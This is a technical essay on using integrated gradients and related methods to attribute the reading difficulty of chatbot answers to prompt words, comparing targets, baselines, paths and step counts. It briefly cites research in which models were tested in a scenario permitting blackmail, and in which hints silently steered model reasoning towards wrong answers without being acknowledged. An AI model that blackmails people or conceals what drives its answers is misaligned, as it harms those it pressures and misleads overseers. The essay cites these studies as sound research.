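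Such pairs are hard to find. Someone could rewrite the model's answer in plainer language, but the model might almost never produce that text, and the contrast would then involve an unrealistic alternative. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Thought Branches*, where they inserted sentences into several models' written reasoning in a test scenario that allowed the models to resort to blackmail. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other texts had no effect on the nearby reasoning 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 11% for sentences the model itself had generated at that point. This suggests taking both the hard and the plain version from the model's own answers, although these will also differ in content. Averaging over many pairs should reduce the effect of those differences, provided they aren't related to difficulty.

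Length confounds this score. Suppose a topic word raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, and the hard version has 200 tokens while the plain one has 100. The hard version gains 20 and the plain one gains 10, so the topic word scores +10 only because the hard version is longer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides the sum by the number of tokens, which would make both gains 0.1 and the score zero. But the averages don't give the odds of the model writing one text rather than the other, since those depend on the sums. Using pairs of similar length avoids having to choose between sums and averages.

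Even with a perfect pair, the scores are in units of log-odds. The audience word's score of 2 means the word multiplied the odds of the hard text by about 7.4. The score doesn't measure how many grades harder the average answer became.

### The expected difficulty of each next word

We can bring difficulty into the target directly by giving every token v in the vocabulary a difficulty d(v), such as its number of syllables or how rare it is. At each position in an answer of n tokens, we average d over the words the model might write next:

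F(x) = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ d(v) p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The answer y now serves only as context. The goal is to find which prompt words made the model more likely to produce harder words at each point in y.

In the earlier example, "The sky is blue because" led to "the" with probability 0.4, "sunlight" with 0.3, "of" with 0.2 and "Rayleigh" with 0.1. The expected number of syllables is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4. If a prompt word moved all the probability of "the" to "sunlight", the expected number would rise to 1.8. But moving probability from "sunlight" to "Rayleigh" would leave it at 1.4, because both words have two syllables. Word rarity would be a better measure of technical vocabulary.

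Attributing this number takes about as much compute as attributing the log-probability of the answer, since one pass gives the probabilities at every position. Existing software may be enough, because Miglani and colleagues say that Captum accepts a custom function of the model's output distribution.

The closest published methods penalise difficult or technical words during training. *Medical Text Simplification* (2023) penalises a model for giving high probability to difficult words, and weights the penalty by each word's Flesch-Kincaid score. An earlier version, in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021), penalises technical words using weights from a simple classifier. Neither method scores the words of a prompt. Both also apply the penalty to a word only when it is the model's top choice. We would drop that condition for attribution, because the top choice can change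 abruptly.

This target ignores sentence length unless we add a term for it, such as one that rises as the probability of a full stop falls. More seriously, it misses any influence that passes through earlier words of the answer. Suppose the audience word affects only whether the answer opens with "Technically" or "Basically", and everything that follows depends on the opening. The two openings have the same number of syllables, so the choice between them doesn't itself change the target. Once we hold "Technically" fixed, the audience word doesn't change any later probabilities either, so it scores zero even though it determined the level of the whole answer. Real models are unlikely to behave so neatly, but the words already written do indicate the level of the text, and much of a prompt's influence may pass through them.

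### A readability predictor fed with soft tokens

A neural network can learn to estimate the reading level of a text from its embeddings, and such a network, unlike a syllable count, has gradients. The remaining obstacle is the random draw between the language model and the predictor. One solution is to replace each drawn token with a soft token, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary weighted by their probabilities:

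eₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x, …) E(v), and F(x) = R(e₁, …, eₙ)

E(v) is the predictor's embedding for token v, and R is its estimate of the grade. In the example about the sky, the soft token would be 40% "the", 30% "sunlight" and so on. Attributing this target shows which prompt words raised the estimated grade of the answer made of these soft tokens.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors this introduces. The paper uses a network that scores text to guide diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The scoring network is trained only on real tokens, so its output becomes less reliable as a soft token moves away from every real embedding. This happens when the language model spreads its probability over many words.

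A common alternative, the straight-through estimator, gives the predictor the token that was actually drawn but calculates the gradient as if it had received the soft token. The predictor then receives real words, but its value and gradient belong to different inputs, and the mismatch grows with the model's uncertainty. Tejaswi and colleagues combine the two approaches, giving more weight to the drawn token when the model is uncertain and more to the soft token when it is confident. This guided generation better than earlier methods did. For attribution, however, completeness requires the true gradient of the target, which neither the straight-through estimator nor the combined method provides, so their scores may not add up to the change in the predicted grade.

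The Gumbel-softmax is a third option that keeps a true gradient. As *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) sets out, it adds random noise gᵢ to each token's log-probability uᵢ and gives that token the weight

exp((uᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

As the temperature τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and the result approaches an ordinary random draw. But at low temperatures, the weights switch abruptly from one token to another, which brings back the original problem in a milder form.

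The amount of computation depends on how we treat the earlier words. If we hold them fixed, one pass per step is enough, but we again miss any influence that passes through them. To include that influence, we must feed each soft token back into the language model and compute gradients backwards through the whole answer. For a 300-token answer, this means 300 steps, each dependent on the ones before it. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) notes that training through a continuous chain of this kind has strong computational limitations.

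*Grad2Reward* (2026) already does half of this. It has a language model judge an answer, then uses the gradient of the verdict to score each token of the answer, which shows which of the answer's words affected the verdict. To find the prompt words responsible, we would have to continue the gradient back through the model that wrote the answer.

### The average grade over many answers

The target that matches the question most closely is the average grade of the answers a model would give:

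F(x) = E[C(y)] = Σ p(y | x) C(y)

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and C(y) is its grade. Each grade is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on the prompt. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

∇F = Σ C(y) ∇p(y | x) = E[C(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

We can sample several responses, score each one for complexity with a measure C, multiply each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and average the results. C doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could be the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a classifier or a human rating.

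We can also subtract any constant b from the grades:

∇F = E[(C(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)]

This leaves the average unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log p(y | x) zero. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs, has long relied on this identity, and *iGRPO* (2026) writes it out for language models. Reinforcement learning takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, while here we take it with respect to the prompt's embeddings. Researchers in that field call b a baseline, but it is unrelated to the baseline prompt.

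Several projects train models using reading level as the reward. In *RephQA* (2025), answers to public-health questions get a higher reward when their Flesch-Kincaid grade is close to 6 and they contain few professional terms. In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023), the reward falls steeply as a summary moves away from the requested level. Both methods change how the model writes, but neither identifies which prompt words make a response complex.

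In the invented model, the average grade is 6 + 8s(c). It rises from 10 at the baseline to 13.05 at the real prompt. Integrated gradients attributes all 3.05 grades of the increase to the audience word and none to the topic word, which is the result we wanted.

Estimates from a few samples can be far from this exact answer. At the real prompt, with b = 0, every answer with wording A gives the topic word a gradient of 14 × 0.047, or +0.66. Every answer with wording B gives it −13.3, and easy answers give it zero. These gradients cancel on average, but B appears only about once in 24 answers, so about two-thirds of all samples of ten answers contain no B. Those samples would usually make the topic word look as if it raised the grade. Setting b to the average grade of 13.05 shrinks the two values to +0.05 and −0.91. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends setting b to the expected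 reward for the same reason, to reduce the variance.

In practice, we have to estimate b as well. If we use the average grade of the same N answers, that average includes the grade we subtract it from, which multiplies the gradient by 1 − 1/N. With 16 answers, a six-grade drop would appear as 5.6 grades. This hardly matters in training, where it only makes each step slightly smaller, but it would stop attributions from adding up to the total change in grade. We can fix this by subtracting from each grade the average of the other 15.

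Length affects this target less directly. The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses averages, so a longer answer doesn't automatically get a higher grade. But the grade is noisier when the answer is short, and long answers make the gradient noisier because their log-probability has more terms. It would be sensible to attribute the number of words separately, using the same samples, to see whether a prompt word such as "briefly" changed the length, the grade or both.

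The biggest drawback is the amount of computation. The average depends on the model's probabilities at each point on the path, so we need new answers at every step. With 50 steps and 100 answers per step, one prompt takes 5,000 answers and 5,000 backward passes, compared with 50 backward passes for the log-probability of a single answer. At points between the baseline and the prompt, the model may also write meaningless text, which can still get a low grade. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) warns that a model rewarded only for accessibility might repeat a common word, as in "is is is", and score well.

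### Templates and hidden reasoning

Chatbot software wraps each user message in a template, which adds markers for the start and end of each turn and often a system prompt with general instructions. These added tokens can affect the answer's difficulty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave template text out of their attributions because it is usually of no interest, and Captum lets users skip special tokens.

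The cleanest way to exclude template tokens from integrated gradients is to keep them the same in the baseline and the prompt. Their scores are then exactly zero, and the scores of the user's words still add up to the change in the target. If we change the template tokens along the path and discard their scores afterwards, the total omits part of the change. It also helps to check the final text that reaches the model. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), one model's template replaced the researchers' system prompt with its own default.

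Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is a bigger complication. If z is the reasoning, the probability of an answer is a sum over everything the model might have reasoned, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) puts it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

One of three ways to handle this is to treat one reasoning text as a fixed part of the input and attribute only the answer. If the reasoning includes the note "the user is a child, so keep it simple", that note may make the answer simple whether or not the prompt contains "child", in which case the word in the prompt gets almost no credit. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this pattern in models that reason about images, where intermediate reasoning tokens get strong attributions and the original evidence gets weak ones.

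We can also treat the reasoning as part of the output. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole response fixed, from the reasoning to the end marker, then masks chosen prompt tokens and divides up the resulting change in the response's log-probability. This gives credit to prompt words that shaped the reasoning. But reasoning is often longer than the answer, so when we study readability, most of the score could explain the wording of reasoning that the user may never read.

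The remaining option is to generate the reasoning again each time, as the average-grade target naturally does. We sample both the reasoning z and the answer y, grade only y, and use the gradient of log p(z, y | x). This includes the prompt's effect on the answer both directly and through the reasoning, but it requires even longer samples.

Macar and colleagues provide evidence that a prompt can affect a model's answer through its reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they took a reasoning text that never mentioned the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. The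 hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning. If we held that reasoning fixed, we would miss this part of the hint's effect.

The same prompt can also produce different conclusions from the same model. When Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 100 times whether to interview a job applicant, some prompts produced a mixture of decisions. They selected eight prompts because the decisions were mixed, and on these an average of 46% of the responses were yes. An attribution based on one response to such a prompt could explain a yes or a no, depending on which response was sampled.

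### Whether the formula measures difficulty

Attributing C is useful only if C measures how hard the text is to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on sentence length and syllables, but research on reading has found many other sources of difficulty. Clark and colleagues counted some of these in text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier at the time, from the Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi families, and the other five were small Llama and Olmo models.

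They collected 120 conversations of up to 12 turns, with another model playing the user, 45 sessions of fixing bugs in software, and 980 essays on school assignments. They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading:

- pairs of words that never occur together in a large reference collection
- long distances between words that depend on each other, such as a subject and its verb
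- clauses like "the book the professor wrote", which leave out "that"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that usually need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites"

To separate style from content, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. For almost all the frontier and near-frontier models, the original sentences contained more rare word pairs than the translated versions in conversations, coding and essays. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". The differences were smaller in the essays. They were also small or absent for Llama and the base Olmo model, but grew in the Olmo version trained to follow instructions and again in the one trained to reason.

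This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. It would simplify a human text somewhat too. But that can't easily explain why the small Llama models changed so much less than the frontier models.

All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than the human texts did. In conversation, most of them also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that". But the human texts were an imperfect match. The comparison for word pairs and inanimate subjects used 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and the one for conversation used film and television subtitles. Some of the gap may be the difference between a schoolchild's essay and an adult's.

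Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and coding favours dense language because it rewards correct results and not clarity. They tested part of this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for every token. Unless a second term kept the model close to its original behaviour, any penalty made it leave out an optional "that" over 98% of the time. The omissions spread to similar constructions that weren't in the training, but to only one of four unrelated ones. This shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but not that it caused the style of the frontier models.

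Pairs of short sentences show how these features affect the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The sentences are too short for the grades to mean much, so only the direction of each difference matters.

| Dense version | Grade | Longer version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book the professor wrote was long. | 2.3 | The book that the professor wrote was long. | 2.3 |
| This asymmetry bites. | 9.2 | This asymmetry causes an issue. | 10.0 |
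| It is a horror movie soundtrack generator. | 9.1 | It is a generator of soundtracks for horror movies. | 7.6 |
| Please calendar the meeting. | 6.6 | Please put the meeting on the calendar. | 4.0 |

The grade rises for the stacked nouns and for "calendar" as a verb, as it should. It hardly changes when "that" is left out. It falls for "this asymmetry bites", although the reading research suggests that the unusual subject makes the sentence harder. So a prompt word that made a model write more compressed sentences could get a negative score, as if it had made the answer easier.

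The average-grade target works with any C, so we could replace the formula with counts like these. Rare word pairs would also work with the expected difficulty of the next word, since the previous word is already fixed, but constructions that span a whole sentence would not.

Another possibility is to measure difficulty by how unlikely each word is according to a language model, since people read unexpected words more slowly. NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* reports that language models predict readers' reactions to an unexpected word well, but are much worse at explaining what happens when readers get confused and go back. Oh and Linzen (2026) add that large models contain far more knowledge than people have and retain earlier words almost perfectly. A technical term or a long-range reference that slows a person down may therefore get a low difficulty score.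 A smaller model, or the simple three-word statistics that Clark and colleagues used, might measure difficulty better.

Clark and colleagues didn't have anyone read the texts, so they don't show that current models' answers take longer to understand. But ScienceNews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which Copilot's imitations of three famous Danish authors seemed to take less mental effort to read than the authors' own writing. This doesn't contradict the counts, because literary imitation is very different from explaining a medical condition or a software bug. Choosing between the formula and the counts would require measuring how people read chatbot answers and seeing which predicts it better.

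## Comparisons of baselines, paths and step counts

Integrated gradients compares a prompt with a baseline prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers to "explain this to a child" average grade 5. If its answers to the baseline "explain this to a reader" average grade 9, "child" scores −4. If the baseline is instead "explain this to a scientist", with answers that average grade 14, "child" scores −9. Both scores are correct, so we have to decide what to compare the prompt with before running the method.

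### What each baseline measures

Most studies use a baseline that is supposed to contain no information. The simplest one sets every embedding to zero, so the scores measure the effect of scaling the embeddings up from zero. No token has an all-zero embedding, so no prompt can produce this baseline, and the model was not trained on it.

Padding tokens are fillers that make a short text as long as the others in its batch. With a padding baseline, the scores measure the effect of replacing the fillers with the prompt's words. Software normally makes the model ignore padding, so the model may never have learned to treat it as neutral when it can't ignore it. Some models have no separate padding token. For Qwen2.5, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) used a padding token that also marks the end of a text, so a padding baseline for that model is a row of end-of-text markers.

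BERT and similar models learn by filling in words that have been replaced by a mask token. With a mask baseline, the scores measure the effect of revealing each word to a model that would otherwise have to guess it. Models that write from left to right, as most chatbots do, usually have no mask token. For these models, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests zeros or padding.

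We can also use the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary as the baseline. The scores then measure how each word differs from an average token. But a simple average gives a rare symbol as much weight as "the", and it probably doesn't match any real token.

A neutral prompt, such as "explain this to a reader", is the only one of these baselines that someone might type. It differs from "explain this to a child" by only one word, so we could run both prompts and attribute the whole change in grade to "child". Integrated gradients becomes useful when several words change. If we compare "explain simply to a child" with "explain it to a reader", the method divides the change in grade between "simply" and "child".

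This baseline has drawbacks too. Words that both prompts share score zero, so the scores don't show whether "explain" leads to harder answers than "describe" would. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, which is hard to arrange for a phrase like "five-year-old". Most importantly, someone has to choose the neutral words, and "reader" and "person" might give different scores.

### The baseline has to produce readable answers

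A classifier returns a number for any input, even a strange one, but the average-grade target requires the model to write answers to the baseline before we can grade them. If the baseline is a row of zero embeddings, the model may write gibberish, and the Flesch-Kincaid formula will still give that gibberish a grade.

If the model writes "the" 300 times without a full stop, the formula treats the text as one sentence of 300 words:

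0.39 × 300 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = 113.2

If the model puts a full stop after every "the", each sentence has one word and the grade is −3.4. Suppose the real prompt asks for a simple explanation and its answers average grade 5. The prompt's word scores must then add up to about −108 without the full stops and +8.4 with them. With the full stops, "simply" and "child" could both get positive scores, as if they had made the answer harder, because the formula rates any ordinary sentence as harder than "The. The. The."

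Completeness holds in both cases, but the attributions add up to a meaningless difference in grade. Limiting the grade to a range such as 0 to 20 would make the numbers look more sensible, but their total would then depend on the chosen limits.

Targets that hold the answer fixed avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything at the baseline, but they still compare the real prompt with a meaningless one.

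The usual advice is to choose a baseline where the model's output is close to zero. This makes sense for a classifier whose zero means neutral. But a text at reading grade zero is far easier than most texts for adults, so zero isn't neutral for readability. It seems better to choose a baseline whose answers are at the model's default reading level. It would also be sensible to sample and read a few baseline answers before computing any scores.

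### Comparisons on text classifiers

The most detailed comparison is in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025). It used BERTAgent, a model that rates text instead of writing it. BERTAgent scores each text for agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. Like a reading grade, the score is a single number for a whole text, but it describes the text the model reads, not a response it writes.

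They compared zero, padding, mask and average baselines on 4,735 tweets, film-review sentences and sentences from personal stories. For each baseline, they removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the agency score changed. They also kept only those words and measured how much of the score remained. Zero, padding and average embeddings gave almost the same results, while the mask was slightly but consistently worse. They chose the zero baseline because it usually gave the model output closest to zero.

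Sinha Roy and Kundu used the same criterion and chose the mask token as their baseline. With 25 to 100 mask tokens as input, their model's output was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.69 to 1.12 for padding. For a single token, however, the output was 1.36 with the mask and 1.40 with padding, so the mask was hardly more neutral.

The two studies used different models, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The mask is also a less natural baseline than it seems. BERT's original training hid only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a text made entirely of masks is unlike the texts BERT was trained on, even though those often contained the mask token.

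*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the parts of each BERT layer and checked whether the scores for the parts combined into the scores for the whole layer. The result depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and little on the baseline for the step that processes each token separately.

Aghababaei and colleagues also asked three psychologists to judge the highlighted words in 200 texts, and excluded 22 texts where at least one judge thought BERTAgent had got the direction of agency wrong. The highlights usually covered the words that expressed agency, but they were less reliable for longer texts and weaker scores. The psychologists saw the highlights only after the software had removed scores that were opposite in sign to the total and grouped related words. In a readability analysis, removing opposing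 scores would hide any word that made an otherwise simple answer harder to read.

### Straight paths through inputs nobody could type

Even with a good baseline, the path passes through inputs that never occur when someone uses the model. Halfway along the line from a zero baseline, for example, every embedding is half its normal size.

Liu and colleagues looked at what happens along this line in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. In their example, the model predicted that a person is "liberal", and a plain gradient gave a high score to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave much larger scores to the first few tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

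They then plotted the gradients at different points on the path. About 1% of the way from the baseline, almost all of the gradient fell on the earliest tokens, and it shrank roughly exponentially with position. The gradients at this point were also very large, so they dominated the average over the path. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the highest gradients. Liu and colleagues blame the bias towards early tokens on attention sinks, a known tendency of language models to attend heavily to the start of a text whatever it contains.

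This diagnosis is based on one sentence and one small model. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the Euclidean length of its list of scores, and the pattern may look different with signed scores.

Their larger test covered six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 story passages, where the model had to predict the last word, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the correct word's log-probability dropped. They then combined these drops into one number, where a larger drop is better.

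Input times gradient uses only the last step of the path, so any difference between it and integrated gradients comes from the rest of the path. Integrated gradients did worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, came within 0.01 in five, and did better in one. The largest gap was for Gemma-3 1B on the stories, where integrated gradients scored 0.69 against 1.56. It did better for Gemma-3 4B on translation, at 1.34 against 1.17, where it also beat all three methods that Liu and colleagues proposed. When they replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, that advantage disappeared.

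Averaging over the path therefore took about 20 times as much computation and usually didn't help. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, so more steps might have worked somewhat better. But they wouldn't remove the large gradients near the baseline, because those are part of the integral.

For a chatbot, keeping the template and system prompt fixed might reduce the bias, because they usually come first, so the start of the text would stay normal along the whole path. A neutral baseline prompt keeps more of the text normal, since only the few words that differ take unusual values. Both ideas seem worth testing, but Liu and colleagues' results apply only to the zero baseline.

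### Training a model to recognise missing words

Another option is to change the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a model trained on masked text has a meaningful baseline. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. The standard training method for such models picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text, replaces tokens with masks at that rate, and trains the model to recover the originals. The model therefore sees texts with anywhere from none to almost all of their tokens masked, and learns what it means for a position to contain no information.

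An ordinary autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the real tokens before it. This training doesn't teach it how to treat a missing word, so zeros and padding are baselines we impose afterwards.

The argument is persuasive for the baseline. This baseline would also help with readability, since a diffusion model given a fully masked prompt can probably still write ordinary text, which we could grade meaningfully. But the argument doesn't justify the straight path, because an embedding halfway between the mask and "child" is no more like a diffusion model's training inputs than any other model's. To stay within the kinds of inputs used in training, we would have to mask whole words in different combinations, as Shapley values do.

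Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That makes it a realistic model for research, but its attribution scores wouldn't explain the answers of the autoregressive models that most people use.

### Moving the path closer to real words

Discretized integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren introduced in 2021, replaces the straight line with a path that passes near real words. For each word in the text, it works backwards from the word to the baseline:

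1. Find the words in the vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to the current word.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor, preferring a word whose numbers already lie between the current word and the baseline.
3. Adjust any numbers outside that range, so that every number moves steadily towards the baseline. The adjusted embedding is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next and add up the results.

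Sanyal and Ren tested this method on nine combinations of BERT-type models and sentiment datasets, and it beat integrated gradients in eight. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. When they replaced the top-ranked 20% of words with padding, the log-probability of the predicted class fell by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for integrated gradients.

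The careful search for anchors may not have caused the improvement. On longer film reviews, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best version and 0.45 for integrated gradients. Across all settings, the correlation between distance from real words and the size of the drop averaged only 0.32.

Sinha Roy and Kundu pointed out that the points on these paths can be bunched together or far from the straight line. Their version, uniform discretized integrated gradients, first places evenly spaced points on the line. It then finds a real word near each point and adjusts that word's numbers as before. On the short film reviews, this raised the drop for DistilBERT to 1.65. They also changed the baseline from padding to the mask, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new path.

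In theory, both methods satisfy completeness, as all path methods do. They do not preserve the symmetry of the straight-line path, because the chain of anchor words can treat two interchangeable inputs differently.

In practice, the scores also fall short of completeness. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests, the sum of the scores differed from the change in the output by a median of 15% to 31% with their method and 30% to 110% with the older one. If the real change were six grades, a gap of 20% would leave 1.2 grades unexplained. Sanyal and Ren reported a gap of only 3.7% for what appears to be the same setup where Sinha Roy and Kundu measured 33%. The two teams probably calculated the gap differently, so these figures are hard to rely on.

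Both papers tested models that classify text or find an answer within it. For a long chatbot response, a path that passes near real words could also produce strange prompts, because the words near "child" and those near "explain" may not make sense together.

### Changing one word at a time

Sequential integrated gradients scores each word while keeping the rest of the prompt intact, so only one word at a time has an unusual embedding. To score "child", for example, it replaces that word's embedding with a mask or another baseline, moves it back to its real value in small steps, and adds up the gradients.

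Completeness no longer holds, because each word now has its own baseline. In the earlier example, "simply" and "child" together lower the grade by six, so complete scores would sum to −6. If either word alone is enough to cause the drop, both score zero and the total is 0. If both words are needed, each scores −6 and the total is −12.

There is also a simpler way to get these numbers. The completeness proof still applies to each word separately, so the scores for the numbers in one word's embedding add up to

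F(prompt) − F(prompt with that word replaced)

We can calculate this by running the model on the two prompts, without computing any gradients. For a 20-word prompt, we need 21 values of the target. Sequential integrated gradients with 50 steps would need 1,000 gradients to get the same word scores.

Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential method took 4.66 seconds per text on short tweets, compared with 0.45 seconds for integrated gradients. The sequential method did better on only one of their two tests, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. For longer texts they ran it with 50 steps instead of 300 to save time, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

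### Smoothing the gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address a different weakness. A tiny change to an input can leave a model's output almost the same but change its attributions a lot, because gradients are irregular. Their method keeps the straight path but uses the gradients only to decide how to share out each change in the target. At each step k, input i gets

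wᵢ × [F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁)], where wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i and τ is a temperature. A high τ makes the shares nearly equal, while a low τ gives most of the change to the inputs with the largest gradients.

Myana and colleagues tested the method on eleven image models. When they slightly altered the images, its scores were on average about 47 times more stable than those of the next-best method. In tests that added or removed the highest-scoring pixels, it did about as well as the best alternatives. They warn that stable scores aren't necessarily faithful. For example, a method that gave every input the same score would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

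The shares always add up to 1, so completeness holds. Squaring the gradients breaks linearity, so we can no longer attribute sentence length and syllables separately and then combine the scores. The method also violates the second part of sensitivity, because an input with zero gradient still contributes exp(0) = 1 to the formula and so gets a share of every change. Even template tokens that are identical in the baseline and the prompt would get a share.

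Losing the signs is a bigger problem for readability. Suppose "child" lowers the grade by 7 and "wavelength" raises it by 1, each independently, so the grade falls from 11 to 5. Integrated gradients gives −7 and +1. If we treat each word as a single number that goes from 0 to 1, the new method with τ = 100 gives −3.7 and −2.3. With τ = 3, the value that worked well for images, it gives almost exactly −6 and 0. Neither result shows that "wavelength" made the answer harder.

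Myana and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies each share by the sign of its gradient. That wouldn't solve the problem here, because the total falls and the gradient for "child" is negative, so "child" would get a positive score. The formula suits image classifiers, where the score for the correct class usually rises along the path.

Tests of twelve baselines add to the evidence that baseline effects depend on the model. The tests measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the object in the picture. Baselines of a single colour gave similar results on two models. Baselines made by scrambling the image reduced the match by 56% to 80% on one model, but by at most 15% on the other.

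### How many steps to use

To check whether the scores add up to the change in the target, Aghababaei and colleagues use the relative error:

error = |sum of scores − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

If the grade falls by 6 and the scores add up to −5.7, the error is 5%, which is the usual limit.

They calculated this error for 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps. It fell little after around 300 steps, especially for the zero and mask baselines, so they recommend 300. But the tests that removed or kept the top words gave almost the same results at every step count from 50 upwards. Fifty steps may therefore be enough to rank the words, but scores in real units need more.

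The mask baseline had the smallest error in their study but the worst results when they removed words. Sanyal and Ren found something similar for their own method. Extra steps made the error larger, because each step added an anchor word and changed the path. They reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% by repeatedly inserting midpoints between the existing points, but the drop in log-probability after replacing the top words shrank slightly, from 1.26 to 1.18. The error is useless as a check on entropy-regularized integrated gradients, because the scores add up exactly even with one step.

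The relative error becomes unstable when the baseline and the prompt have similar reading grades. An error of 0.3 grades is 5% of a six-grade change but 60% of a half-grade change, so it is better to report the error in grades.

The average grade is also only an estimate. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 grades, an average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.15, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.21. A gap of 0.3 grades could then be due to chance, even without counting the noise in the gradients, and adding steps wouldn't necessarily fix this.

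It also helps to compare the scores of individual words at two step counts, such as 50 and 100, using several independent samples of answers for each. If "child" moves from −4 to −3 while "simply" moves from −2 to −3, the total stays the same even though the individual scores haven't converged.

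## Studies of readability classifiers checked against human editors and readers

The nearest published use of integrated gradients on readability is in *Reading Between the Lines*, where Khallaf, Eugeni and Sharoff (2025) applied the method to a classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex. The study doesn't involve a prompt, so the scores show which words of a sentence pushed the classifier towards "complex". The researchers then compared those words with the changes that human editors had made to the same texts.

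One study examined what makes texts hard for people with intellectual disabilities. The researchers collected over 76 texts from the Scottish care service, the manifestos for the 2024 UK general election and a disability charity. Each text came in standard English and in Easy to Read English, a simplified form for people who have trouble reading. For the classifier, they further trained multilingual BERT on simple and difficult sentences from Wikipedia, so it did not learn about difficulty from the Scottish texts or the people those texts were for.

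Khallaf and colleagues give no accuracy for this classifier. In *Explainable Prediction of Text Complexity*, Gârbacea, Guo and colleagues (2020) found that BERT was right 81% of the time on a similar task with Wikipedia sentences. If the Scottish classifier was about as accurate, some of its word scores explain wrong answers.

### One sentence, scored word by word

The classifier gave one sentence from the Scottish texts a 98% probability of being complex. With each word's score in brackets, the sentence reads:

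In the sentence "Provide financially sustainable care, giving security and stability to people and their carers", the words with the highest attribution scores are "sustainable" (+0.30), "stability" (+0.28) and "security" (+0.25). "Provide" (+0.18), "care" (+0.15), "people" (+0.12), "giving" (+0.10) and "their" (+0.05) also have positive scores. The negative scores belong to "financially" (−0.10), "carers" (−0.08), "to" (−0.03) and both uses of "and" (−0.02 and −0.04).

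Khallaf and colleagues point out that "sustainable", "stability" and "security" scored highest, while words like "and" and "to" scored close to zero. Other scores are harder to explain. According to the scores, "financially", which has four syllables, made the sentence slightly easier, while "people" made it harder. The classifier may have learned something odd about these words, or the effect of the whole phrase "financially sustainable" may have been assigned to "sustainable". The scaled-down embeddings along the integration path could also have distorted the scores. We can't determine which of these happened from one list of scores.

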